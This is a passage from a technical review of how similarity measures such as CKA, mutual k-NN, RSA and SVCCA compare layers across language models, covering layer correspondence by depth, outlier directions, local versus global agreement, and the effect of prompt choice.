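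The block bootstrap deals with this by building scrambled grids that have the same kind of patches. Wolfram and Schein drew 5-by-5 patches at random from the real grid, allowing overlaps and repeats, and assembled them into a new grid of the same size. Cells within a patch stay next to each other, but a patch from the diagonal can land anywhere. They did this 100,000 times for each pair of models and counted how often the gap between the band and the rest was at least as large in the scrambled grid as in the real one. For most pairs, none of the scrambled grids had a gap that large. The largest p-value was $4.84\times10^{-3}$, thousands of times larger than the t-test's maximum but still well below the usual threshold of 0.05.

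This test is sounder because it measures whether the high scores lie along the diagonal more than we would expect from patchiness alone. Its result still depends on patch size. With 10-by-10 patches, the largest p-value rises to 0.0154, and some blocks of similar layers may be wider than ten layers. The test also reshuffles the cells of one grid without drawing new texts, so it can't show whether the diagonal would appear with other inputs, and with some inputs it does not appear.

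A more serious limitation is how wide the band can be. It contains 3 per cent of the cells (32 of 1,024) for two 32-layer models, such as Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, 26 per cent for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 61 per cent for the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B. A high mean in such a wide band shows only that scores are lower in the two corners outside it, where early layers of one model meet late layers of the other.

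The test is therefore strictest for models of equal depth. For these models, it gives good evidence that individual layers correspond, but it can't show whether they match by relative depth or by layer number, because layers with the same relative depth also have the same number. Comparing models of different depths could separate the two explanations, but the band is then wide enough to include both. The better evidence for relative depth is that the best-matching layers stay close to the same relative depth.

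### What "stretched and squeezed" means

Wolfram and Schein conclude that models go through largely the same progression of arrangements, "stretched and squeezed to fit into different architectures". Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B show what this involves. If the stretching were uniform, each layer of Mistral would correspond to two and a half layers of Llama all the way through. In their grid it is uneven:

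- The early layers correspond almost one to one.
- In the middle, many layers of Llama correspond to a few layers of Mistral.
- The late layers all resemble one another fairly closely, so the diagonal is weaker there.

They describe this as typical and say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one. The table shows how far the matching layers in this pair are from the same relative depth.

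| Layer of Mistral-7B | Layer of Llama-3.1-70B with the same number | Layer of Llama-3.1-70B at the same relative depth | Generalized diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 12 or 13 | 5 to 53 |
| 10 | 10 | 25 | 10 to 58 |
| 15 | 15 | 37 or 38 | 15 to 63 |

If layer 15 of Mistral matches layer 15 of Llama, the matching layers are at a relative depth of 0.47 in Mistral and 0.19 in Llama. The remaining 17 layers of Mistral then have to match the remaining 65 of Llama, nearly four for each. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that best matches stay close to proportional in every pair, unless "close" allows large deviations. Relative depth is probably a good approximation for models with similar numbers of layers, but a poor one for the early layers of models whose layer counts differ greatly.

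In the Pythia models, too, the early block stayed three layers long as the models grew deeper. Both findings fit Wolfram and Schein's proposed explanation that every model, whatever its size, needs a certain number of layers to parse its input. The middle layers might do more abstract work that a small model has to compress or leave out. Wolfram and Schein offer this only as a possibility, and similarity scores cannot show what the layers do.

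For each layer in one model of a pair, one could easily measure how far its best match in the other model is from the layer with the same number and from the layer at the same relative depth. Averaging these distances separately for early, middle and late layers would show where each way of matching layers works. This would be more informative than checking whether a wide band scores higher than the rest of the grid.

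### How much of this can CKA confirm?

The strongest evidence that layers match by relative depth across families comes from mutual k-NN, not from CKA. Wolfram and Schein say that nobody before them had systematically studied affinity matrices for language models with different architectures. They list the Pythia study by Brown and colleagues among earlier work whose similarity measures did not reveal the diagonal pattern that this matching produces. This may be partly because CKA gives the most weight to directions with large variance, a few of which can persist through many layers.

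Wolfram and Schein acknowledge that some earlier studies found signs of a diagonal pattern. Wu and colleagues (2020) found one in some comparisons of early language models, notably between the smaller and larger versions of Google's BERT. Unlike Wolfram and Schein, they also found that early layers were more alike across models than late ones.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) is another study that did not find the diagonal, but it does show a rougher correspondence by depth. It compared features instead of prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature ideally stands for one concept. The researchers paired features that were active on the same tokens in two models, then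 measured whether the paired features were arranged similarly in both, using RSA and SVCCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards the directions with little variance.

Lan and colleagues found that middle layers matched middle layers best. Layers 2 and 3 of the six-layer Pythia-70M were most similar to layers 4 to 7 of the twelve-layer Pythia-160M, and its last layer was most similar to the larger model's late layers. Layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, at relative depths of 0.42 and 0.50, had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. Their RSA score was much lower, at 0.195, but random pairing gave only 0.0004. Early layers scored low, the opposite of what Brown and colleagues found with CKA on tokens. Lan and colleagues typically kept only about a fifth of their feature pairs after removing poor matches, so the scores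 describe the part of each model that was easiest to match. Most of their comparisons were within a family or between two generations of one.

CKA results between families are less useful here because they usually omit most layer pairs. *Ventriloquist LLMs* has heat maps of CKA between instruction-tuned models from different developers, but each cell compares only the two models' final layers. The inputs are Alpaca instructions and TriviaQA questions, and each row of an activation matrix is the mean over a text's tokens. Many pairs of models score above 0.5, though scores vary considerably. Final layers all have a relative depth of 1, so these scores are compatible with matching by depth, but the heat maps do not show whether a final layer would score just as high with a middle layer of the other model.

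A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret here. The paper gives the ordinary CKA formula and evaluates it on 2,000 held-out texts. With that many texts, random matrices with 4,096 columns would score about 0.67. Only a control with shuffled texts would show how much of the real scores is bias. *Ventriloquist LLMs* describes such a control for SVCCA but not for CKA.

Usama and Chang compared 14 models from eight families (91 pairs) and plotted CKA at five evenly spaced depths, after rescaling every model to 20 layers. The scores were uniformly high in the early layers and lower in the later ones. By rescaling the models, they assumed that layers at the same relative depth match. To test this, they would also have to report scores for layers at different depths, such as layer 5 of one rescaled model against layer 15 of another. If those scores were equally high, the similarity would not depend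 on matching depth.

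## Why do similarity measures disagree about the same models?

Mutual k-NN shows a diagonal between models from different developers, while CKA more often shows blocks. Those results come from different models and texts, but measures can also disagree when everything else is the same. Klabunde and colleagues found an early example in 2023, when they compared the last layers of eleven base models with about 7 billion parameters each, including Llama, Falcon, OPT, GPT-J, Pythia and StableLM Alpha. Their prompts came from HumanEval and from Winogrande, a common-sense test in which a model picks one of two options to fill a blank in a sentence. For HumanEval, they added two versions of CodeLlama, a model trained on code.

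Their main comparison used four measures:

- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one representation matrix to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the distance that remains.
- Aligned cosine similarity uses the same rotation, then averages the cosine similarity between matching rows.
- The norm of the RSM difference is the distance between the two models' tables of cosine similarities among prompts.
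- Jaccard similarity is the version of mutual k-NN that divides by the size of the two neighbour sets combined.

On Winogrande, Falcon stood out from the other models by Procrustes and Jaccard similarity, but much less so by the other two measures, by which GPT-J and OPT seemed more dissimilar. The choice of measure could therefore change which model a researcher picked out as the exception. The average rank correlation between the measures' results was 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval, where 1 would mean that all the measures ranked the pairs of models in the same order.

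None of the four measures is affected by rotation or overall scale, so neither property can explain why they disagree. Procrustes and aligned cosine similarity use the same rotation, so their different results for Falcon must come from the final step, where Procrustes computes a distance and aligned cosine similarity averages cosines. Prompts with long activation vectors have more weight in the distance, while all prompts have equal weight in the average.

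Klabunde and colleagues suggest that a few dimensions with a high mean and variance can mask differences in all the others when a measure relies on cosine similarity. This can't be the whole explanation, since their Jaccard measure also uses cosine similarity to find neighbours, yet it singled out Falcon. The patterns still differed between measures when they repeated the comparison with centred activations and added CKA and RSA.

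The study reports two limits: it covers only one size of model, and it used fewer prompts than dimensions, so the rotation could partly fit chance patterns and make the two alignment measures too high. It shows that the choice of measure matters but doesn't establish why. Later work and some simple arithmetic explain more.

### A few directions can dominate the score

Suppose that the activations of two models have one direction in common, with a variance of 100. Each model also has 50 further directions with a variance of 1, which are unrelated to anything in the other model. If there are enough prompts for chance correlations to be negligible, the numerator of CKA is 100² = 10,000, up to a constant that cancels. The squared variances in each model add up to 100² + 50 × 1² = 10,050, so

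$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}050}\,\sqrt{10{,}050}}=0.995$$

If we remove the shared direction from both models, CKA falls to 0. The original score is close to 1 even though the models have nothing in common in 50 of their 51 directions.

The score is so high because CKA squares the variances. With a shared direction of variance $s$, it equals $s^2/(s^2+50)$:

| Variance of the shared direction | Share of total variance | CKA |
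|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 17% | 0.67 |
| 100 | 67% | 0.995 |

One way to detect this problem is to compute each layer's effective dimension, the number of directions that carry most of its variance. A common definition, the participation ratio, divides the squared sum of the variances by the sum of their squares. Here the ratio is 150² / 10,050, or about 2.2, although each layer has 51 directions.

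A dominant direction can also lower the score if only one model has it. Adding a direction with variance 1,000 to the first model lowers CKA from 0.995 to 0.10, even though the models still share everything they did before.

Language models do have such directions. Besides the few dimensions with a high mean and variance, many models produce an extremely long vector at the first token. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measured the ratio of this vector's length to the typical length. The ratio peaks at about 310 in Llama-3.1-8B, at 203 in Mistral-7B and at 11 in Gemma-3-12B, but never exceeds 1.5 in OLMo-2-7B.

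Llama's tokenizer puts the same special marker at the start of every text, so the first vector is identical for all prompts. With mean pooling, centring would remove this vector's effect only if every text had the same length. If an ordinary token's vector has norm 1, a first vector with norm 310 adds 3.1 to the mean of a 100-token text and 1.55 to that of a 200-token text. The pooled vectors then vary with text length along one direction. Two models with such a large first vector could have a high CKA largely because they share this variation with text length. Last-token activations avoid this problem, though they can still have a few dominant dimensions.

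Gahtan and colleagues tested how much such outliers affect CKA between the layers of a single model. They ran 16 decoder-only models on 10,000 educational web passages, averaged each passage's token vectors, and summarized the CKA scores in a number called effective depth. Their definition weights the average CKA at each distance between layers, but it simplifies to

$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{CKA}(H_i,H_j)}$$

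where $H_i$ is the representation matrix of layer $i$ and $L$ is the number of layers. Effective depth is therefore 1 divided by the mean CKA over the model's whole grid of layers, including each layer with itself. If all layers were identical by CKA, it would be 1.

They then repeated the measurement with several controls. One replaced the mean over the passage with the second token's vector. Another scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging. The others removed either the first principal component or the first three from each layer. The table gives the mean CKA between layers for five of the models, calculated from the published results.

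| Model | No control | Second token only | Tokens scaled to equal length | Top component removed | Top three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the controls make the layers more similar. We would expect this if the first-token spike is much larger in some layers than in others, like the direction that only one model had in the example above. In OLMo-2-7B, where the first token is hardly longer than the rest, scaling the tokens changes almost nothing, but removing the top components lowers the mean CKA, which suggests that the layers share those directions.

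The second-token control avoids the first token, but its results are harder to interpret because each row depends on at most two tokens instead of a whole passage. This difference may explain more of the fall from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3.5-9B than outliers do.

Without controls, the means for these five models range from 0.44 to 0.88. Removing the top three components narrows the range to 0.70 to 0.80. Much of the apparent difference between the models therefore came from a few directions, but the layers within each model remain highly similar without them.

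We can't tell from these results how much outliers affect CKA between two different models, but the same controls would be easy to apply there. If a high score between Llama and Gemma fell sharply after one component was removed from each, the original score would be weak evidence that the models arrange texts alike in any broader sense.

### Agreement is weaker among close neighbours

Global and local measures would also disagree on the example with one shared direction. If the activations are normally distributed, the correlation between the two models' squared distances is 0.995, the same as CKA. But mutual k-NN would be very low, because the two models would agree on only a few per cent of a typical prompt's ten nearest neighbours. With 2,048 prompts, each typical prompt has hundreds of others close to it along the shared direction, and the 50 unrelated directions largely determine which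 of them are nearest.

Comparing a CKA of 0.9 with a mutual k-NN of 0.3 can't establish that real models agree less locally, because the two scores are on different scales. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) addresses this with neighbourhood-weighted RSA, which uses one correlation throughout and changes only how much each pair of sentences counts.

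First, they rank all pairs of sentences by distance in each model. Let $u_{ij}$ be the rank of sentences $i$ and $j$ in model A and $v_{ij}$ their rank in model B. Each pair gets a weight $W_{ij}$, and the score is the weighted correlation between the ranks:

$$\frac{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde u_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}W_{ij}\,\tilde v_{ij}^2}}$$

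Here $\tilde u_{ij}$ and $\tilde v_{ij}$ are the ranks minus their weighted means. In the simplest version, a pair has weight 1 if either sentence is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours in at least one of the models, and 0 otherwise. When $k$ is large enough to include every pair, the formula gives ordinary RSA with rank correlation.

Wu and Khosla applied this to two collections of 10,000 web sentences. The average score was about 0.10 with $k=50$, their smallest neighbourhood, about 0.31 with $k=2{,}000$, and about 0.53 over all pairs. Scores on 2,000 short sentences from a neuroscience study were lower but followed the same pattern.

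The method can score local agreement higher or lower than global agreement, as Wu and Khosla show with 20 artificial points in five groups. When two representations had identical distances within groups but different arrangements of the groups, the score was 1.00 for the smallest neighbourhoods and 0.14 over all pairs. When the groups were in the same places but the points within each were shuffled, the score was −0.16 for nearest neighbours and 0.93 over all pairs.

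Even so, a local score of 0.10 may reflect agreement well above chance. The weighting keeps a pair if it is close in *either* model. If two models were unrelated, about half of the kept pairs would be close in A and at an arbitrary distance in B, and the other half would be the reverse. Small distances in one model would then tend to go with larger distances in the other, producing a negative correlation. In a simple case where neighbouring pairs all rank near the bottom and other distances are spread evenly, unrelated models would score about −0.6. Part of the rise from 0.10 to 0.53 may therefore come from this bias shrinking as the neighbourhoods grow.

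Another version of the weighting avoids the problem:

$$W_{ij}=\sqrt{e^{-D^A_{ij}/\tau}\,e^{-D^B_{ij}/\tau}}$$

$D^A_{ij}$ and $D^B_{ij}$ are the distances between sentences $i$ and $j$ in the two models, and a smaller $\tau$ gives more weight to close pairs. The weight is the product of one factor per model, so unrelated models should score about zero for any $\tau$. Wu and Khosla found the same pattern with these weights, so the gap between local and global agreement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

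How far the result applies to today's decoder-only models is also uncertain. Eight of the 16 models are encoders, such as BERT and RoBERTa, which use the text on both sides of each token. The others are two versions of GPT-2 and six Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 7 billion parameters. Only 28 of the 120 possible pairs consist of two decoder-only models. Wu and Khosla averaged over pairs, so the level of agreement among decoders could differ from that average.

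They also made this comparison only at the penultimate layer, averaging over each sentence's tokens, although they repeated other analyses at several depths. The gap between local and global agreement could be larger or smaller in the middle layers.

Weak local agreement is compatible with the diagonal that Wolfram and Schein found using mutual k-NN, since a diagonal can appear even if all the scores are low. It is also compatible with evidence that local similarity, corrected for chance, increases with model size, because similarity can increase and still be low.

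### What counts as a difference?

Measures also disagree because they allow for different transformations before they register a difference. For two representation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centred columns, several of them amount to finding the matrix $M$ that minimizes

$$\lVert X-YM\rVert_F^2$$

Orthogonal Procrustes allows only rotations and reflections, while linear predictivity allows any matrix, including one that stretches some directions, shrinks others and discards the rest. If $Y$ contains all the information in $X$ plus much more, linear predictivity can give a perfect score for predicting $X$ from $Y$ and a poor one for predicting $Y$ from $X$. Procrustes and CKA give the same score regardless of the order of $X$ and $Y$.

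We can turn the Procrustes distance into a similarity score that is easier to compare with CKA:

$$\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F}$$

The numerator of the Procrustes score is the sum of the singular values of $Y^{\top}X$, which measure how strongly the two representations covary along matching directions. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squares of these singular values, so a single large direction dominates CKA more than it dominates Procrustes. In the example with one shared direction, the Procrustes score is 100/150, or 0.67, which is the share of variance that the models have in common.

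For each matrix, SVCCA keeps just enough principal components to explain a chosen share of the variance, often 99 per cent. It then averages the canonical correlations between the two sets of components. Every component it keeps counts equally, whatever its variance. In the same example, SVCCA keeps the shared direction and 49 of the unrelated ones, so the average correlation is 1/50, or 0.02.

In the four-prompt example, $X$ separates cookery from law, while $Y$ also separates statements from questions. Doubling the column of $Y$ for statements and questions shows the effect of stretching. The table compares the measures on this example before and after the doubling, and on the example with one shared direction.

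| Measure | One shared direction | Four prompts | Four prompts, column doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.995 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Linear regression, share of X explained by Y | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear regression, share of Y explained by X | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| SVCCA, keeping 99% of variance | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

These numbers are all correct, but the pair with one shared direction is the most similar of the three by CKA and the least similar by SVCCA.

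SVCCA's score can also change abruptly because of its cut-off. If we multiply the column for statements and questions by ten instead of two, that column accounts for just over 99 per cent of the variance in $Y$. SVCCA then discards the column for topics, and the score drops from 1 to 0. Linear regression still predicts $X$ perfectly from $Y$.

More flexible maps also need more data. With enough free parameters, a linear map can fit unrelated activations, just as the rotation could partly fit chance patterns in the comparison of Falcon and the other models. Wu and Khosla fit their maps on one set of sentences and evaluate them on another. Scores from a study that fits and evaluates maps on the same prompts aren't comparable with theirs, even if both studies call the measure linear predictivity.

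### Can any measure be called right?

Similarity scores are difficult to check because there is no independent record of how similar two models are. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) instead tests 24 measures on sets of models with known differences. The benchmark covers language models, image classifiers and graph neural networks, which process linked items such as papers that cite one another.

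Two of the six tests compare similarity scores with model behavior. Among models trained identically except for their random seeds, they check whether pairs with less similar representations also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three other tests use groups of models trained under different conditions: with correct or random labels, with or without an artificial cue that gives away the answer, or with different amounts of altered training data. A good measure should give higher scores to pairs within a group than to pairs from different groups. The last test checks whether similarity falls as layers within a model get further apart.

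No measure did best for every type of model. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image classifiers and eleventh for graph networks. The paper recommends CKA or distance correlation, a related measure based on distances, for language models. But two of the three language models tested, BERT and ALBERT, are encoders, and the only decoder-only model is SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters.

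The researchers fine-tuned the same SmolLM2 base model repeatedly on two tasks and compared the final token's vector at the last layer. In SST2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in MNLI, it classifies how two sentences are logically related. The table shows two of the tests. For output differences, it gives the rank correlation between a measure and the difference in the models' predicted probabilities. A positive value means that models with less similar representations tend to have less similar outputs. For the artificial cue, 1 means that the measure separates the groups perfectly.

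| Measure | Output differences, MNLI | Output differences, SST2 | Artificial cue, MNLI | Artificial cue, SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Aligned cosine similarity | 0.66 | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Linear regression | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SVCCA | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| RSA | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
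| Jaccard similarity | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Of these measures, CKA has the highest correlation with output differences on SST2, but it has almost none on MNLI, where aligned cosine similarity does best. Both tasks use the same base model, so knowing the architecture is not enough to choose a measure. CKA is more consistent at detecting the artificial cue. It also separated models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones almost perfectly on both tasks, but so did most of the other measures.

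A small change in how researchers prepare the activations can matter as much as the choice of measure. ReSi includes two versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether they first scale each representation matrix to the same overall size. On BERT models trained on SST2 with different proportions of random labels, the version with scaling scored 0.49 at separating the groups, while the version without it scored 0.86. Overall size, which CKA always discards, evidently carried information about how those models had been trained.

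The benchmark provides little evidence about comparisons between families. The SmolLM2 models all start from the same weights, and the tests measure how well a method detects differences that fine-tuning produced. A method that does this well may still give misleading results when comparing Llama with Gemma, which differ in width, training data and tokenizer, and possibly in which directions dominate their activations. Most of the tests also use only the last layer, so they provide little guidance on comparing middle layers.

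For such comparisons, reporting CKA with and without the top components, together with a local measure, would be more informative than looking for a single best score. If all three show the same pattern, that pattern is unlikely to depend on a few directions or on distant pairs of prompts. If they disagree, the way they disagree helps show what the models have in common.

Researchers cannot use a network's behaviour to choose between measures either, because its activations can change without any change in its output. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari and colleagues (2022) found that they could often alter CKA scores without substantially changing what the networks did. In the four-prompt example, doubling a column of $Y$ lowered the CKA, but halving the next layer's weights on that column would keep the network's output the same.

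## How much does the choice of prompts change the result?

A CKA score describes two models on one set of prompts, and the same models can score very differently on another set. In the four-prompt example, CKA is 0.71 because only layer $Y$ separates statements from questions. If we drop the two questions, the remaining prompts differ only in topic, which both layers represent, and CKA rises to 1. If we keep only the two cookery prompts, the two rows of $X$ are identical, so the score is undefined. If we keep all four prompts but replace cookery and law with topics that lie twice as far apart in both layers, CKA is 0.97.

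Random web texts resemble that last set of prompts. They differ mainly in topic, so they mostly test whether models represent topics and concepts similarly, as Wu and Khosla point out. Sentences that differ only in a negation, or in who did what to whom, test finer distinctions.

Rankings of model pairs seem to carry over between sets of inputs better than the scores do. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that the scores changed with the dataset, but model pairs' scores on one dataset correlated with their scores on another at 0.756 on average. For language models, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) computed CKA for 276 pairs on encyclopedia text (WikiText), two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions.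 Scores on GSM8K and WikiText agreed relatively little, so even the ranking may change between prose and arithmetic. Prompts also affect how much different similarity measures agree with one another. The four measures that Klabunde and colleagues compared agreed less on Winogrande than on HumanEval.

### When the inputs are already alike

Two networks can have a high CKA score just because both preserve similarities that were already in the inputs. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, so almost any network, even one with random weights, will give them similar activations in its first layers. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) treat this input similarity as a confounder and propose a correction in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*.

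CKA is the cosine between two tables of similarities, so the size of the effect is easy to calculate. Let $K^0$ be the table of similarities among the raw inputs. If each layer's table has a cosine of 0.95 with $K^0$, and the two have nothing else in common, their CKA is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.90. The correction subtracts from each layer's table $K$ the part that $K^0$ predicts:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(K^0_{ij})^2}$$

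The corrected score is the CKA between the two remainders, after a technical step that removes their negative eigenvalues.

Cui and colleagues illustrated this with 20 photographs and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. Two copies of the network corrupted with heavy random noise had a CKA of 0.99, while the original and a version fine-tuned on the same kind of photograph had a CKA of 0.95. After correction, the CKA was 0.43 for the corrupted pair and 0.72 for the fine-tuned pair. With so few photographs, some of the uncorrected 0.99 may come from the upward bias of the ordinary formula.

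The correction mainly helps in early layers. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues used CKA to distinguish pairs of trained networks from pairs with random weights. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA identified every trained pair, while ordinary CKA identified either none or 28 per cent, depending on how they made the random networks. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than a few trained pairs.

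Applying this correction to language models requires choosing how to measure similarity between the input texts. Pixels provide an obvious $K^0$ for images, but a researcher could compare texts by their shared words, length or embeddings, and each choice would remove something different from the score. If $K^0$ captured similarity of topic, the correction would also remove some of the agreement researchers want to measure, since grouping texts by topic is part of what a shared representation would involve.

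### Where the diagonal disappears

Wolfram and Schein repeated their comparison of 24 models using other texts. The diagonal generally appears with other web text, such as IMDB film reviews, but some other inputs produce different patterns.

The clearest exception is a set of 2,048 strings, each made up of 100 random letters, digits and punctuation marks. Different models often give these strings the same nearest neighbours, but not at matching depths. Early and late layers all resemble one another, while middle layers differ from model to model. Wolfram and Schein found that the nearest neighbours in early and late layers are strings that share the last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" has other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours.

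Two layers can have a mutual k-NN of 0.45 even if they have nothing in common except sensitivity to the final character. If the strings use 94 different characters, about 22 of the other 2,047 end in the same character as a given string. If each layer's ten neighbours were drawn at random from those 22, the two layers would agree on nearly half of them, compared with 0.5 per cent if they were drawn from the whole set. The diagonal on web text is harder to explain this way, because the neighbours there change from layer to layer.

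Another test gave one model English passages from books and the other model German translations, so matching words could explain little of the agreement. Scores were lower than with a single language, but a weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers were more similar to one another than to early or late ones. Some of the shared progression therefore seems to come from the passages' content, though translations also preserve features such as length and closing punctuation.

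The choice of prompts can affect how similar even two versions of the same model look. Wolfram and Schein compared the base version of Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. On web text, corresponding layers were strongly similar at every depth. On prompts from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, similarity was much lower in the late layers. Wolfram and Schein suggest that late layers may perform the functions that instruction tuning changes most, or that Google may have tuned only those layers.

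What each version predicts after the last token could explain why the difference depends on the prompts. At the end of a news article, both versions predict how the article continues. At the end of an instruction, the tuned version starts an answer, while the base version may continue the text in some other way. Comparing the two versions only on web text would have missed most of what tuning changed.

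### Are models more alike on problems they get wrong?

Usama and Chang, of KAIST, sorted prompts by difficulty instead of by source. Their main group consists of 14 instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they added Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B as a check at larger scale. They used 800 problems, 200 each from GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text). They computed linear CKA at the last input token and averaged it over the 91 pairs of models in the main group.

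Usama and Chang called a problem hard if at most four of the 14 models answered it correctly, and easy if at least ten did. CKA averaged 0.897 on the 201 hard problems and 0.830 on the 224 easy ones. With the two largest models, the scores were 0.901 and 0.839. Mutual k-NN was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. They argue that this is the opposite of what the Platonic representation hypothesis predicts, which is that models should be most alike where they represent reality successfully.

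The result differs between benchmarks. On GSM8K it is reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | +0.110 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.084 |
| HellaSwag | +0.007 |
| GSM8K | −0.122 |
| All four together | +0.067 |

Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics differs because few methods lead to a correct answer, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. For the other benchmarks, they propose that hard problems spread attention more widely, so every model mixes information from the whole prompt in much the same way. In six models, they found that attention was more spread out on problems that fewer models solved. But they measured spread with entropy, which can reach higher values on longer prompts, so prompt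 length could explain part of the correlation.

Gaps of this size could also arise without any effect of difficulty, but the unequal sizes of the two groups cannot explain the overall gap. The ordinary CKA formula gives higher scores when there are fewer inputs, which slightly favours the hard group. With 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones, this would account for a difference of less than 0.03 even if the models' activations were unrelated, and for less if they were similar. In a further test with four base models, the easy group was smaller, with 100 problems against 173, and CKA was still higher on the hard problems, at 0.962 against 0.827.

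Within a single benchmark, group size could matter much more, because only 200 problems are divided among hard, medium and easy. If two groups both had a score of 0.70 without bias, and the activations had an effective dimension of 40, the ordinary formula would give about 0.79 for a group of 100 problems and 0.90 for a group of 20. If most models failed most of GSM8K, the easy group would be small and its score would be too high, which is the direction of the reversal. On a benchmark where the models did well, the hard group would be small and its score would be too high instead. The published counts of hard and easy problems cover all four benchmarks together, so we cannot tell from them whether this happened.

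Upward bias can also differ between groups of similar size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) links the chance level of CKA to effective dimension, with a higher level when the activations vary in more directions. If the true score were 0.80 for both of the main groups, effective dimensions of about 190 for the hard problems and 40 for the easy ones would reproduce the scores of 0.897 and 0.830. That is a large difference in dimension for two samples from the same benchmarks, and mutual k-NN, which does not share this bias, also showed a gap. Bias alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, but debiased CKA would settle the question.

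Differences in variety are a more serious possibility. In the earlier example, two models share one direction and have 50 unrelated directions, each with a variance of 1. If the shared direction only separates the problems of two benchmarks, its variance is greatest when the benchmarks are equally common and falls by a quarter when the mix is three to one. If that variance is 21 for the even mix, CKA is 0.90 for the even mix and 0.83 for the uneven one. The whole gap could therefore appear if the easy problems came mostly from one benchmark and the hard ones from several, even if difficulty had no effect on the models' activations.

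The table gives some reason to suspect this. The four gaps within benchmarks average 0.02, less than a third of the gap for all the problems combined. A varying mix of benchmarks cannot explain the gaps for ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA, but those are the comparisons with unknown group sizes, and topics can also vary within a benchmark.

The robustness checks do not resolve these questions, because they varied the format of the prompts but not the mix of benchmarks. Usama and Chang tried three formats: the question alone, the question with an instruction to reason step by step, and the question after three examples. CKA was higher on hard problems with all three, and the standard deviation across formats was below 4 per cent, so the result is unlikely to depend on one format.

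They also repeated the analysis with random samples of 50, 100 and 150 problems per benchmark. The gap was stable with at least 100 problems, but this sampling shrinks the hard and easy groups together instead of making them equal in size. They report that the variance of CKA was below 0.008. Taken literally, that would allow a standard deviation of nearly 0.09, which is larger than the overall gap.

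A better test would draw equal numbers of hard and easy problems from each benchmark, match them for length and use debiased CKA. Until someone runs that test, the study is good evidence that scores differ between groups of prompts but weak evidence that difficulty is the reason. Usama and Chang also used probes and ablations to examine the separate question of whether the models use the information they share.

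### Changing one property at a time

Benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in scores. Wu and Khosla wrote or selected sentences in which only certain properties vary. They used RSA to score agreement, with the same mix of encoders and decoder-only models and the same averaged penultimate-layer vectors as in their work on close neighbours.

One experiment measured RSA between models on groups of 50 related sentences and on a baseline of 150 unrelated sentences, which averaged 0.48. Groups of sentences with the same meaning scored 0.50. Since meaning barely varies within such a group, this agreement must come mostly from wording, structure or length. Groups that shared a grammatical form but differed in content scored only 0.33. Agreement between models on varied sentences therefore doesn't depend on topic alone, and differences in form seem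 to contribute a good deal. However, another language model generated these sentences and may have introduced regularities that are easy to detect.

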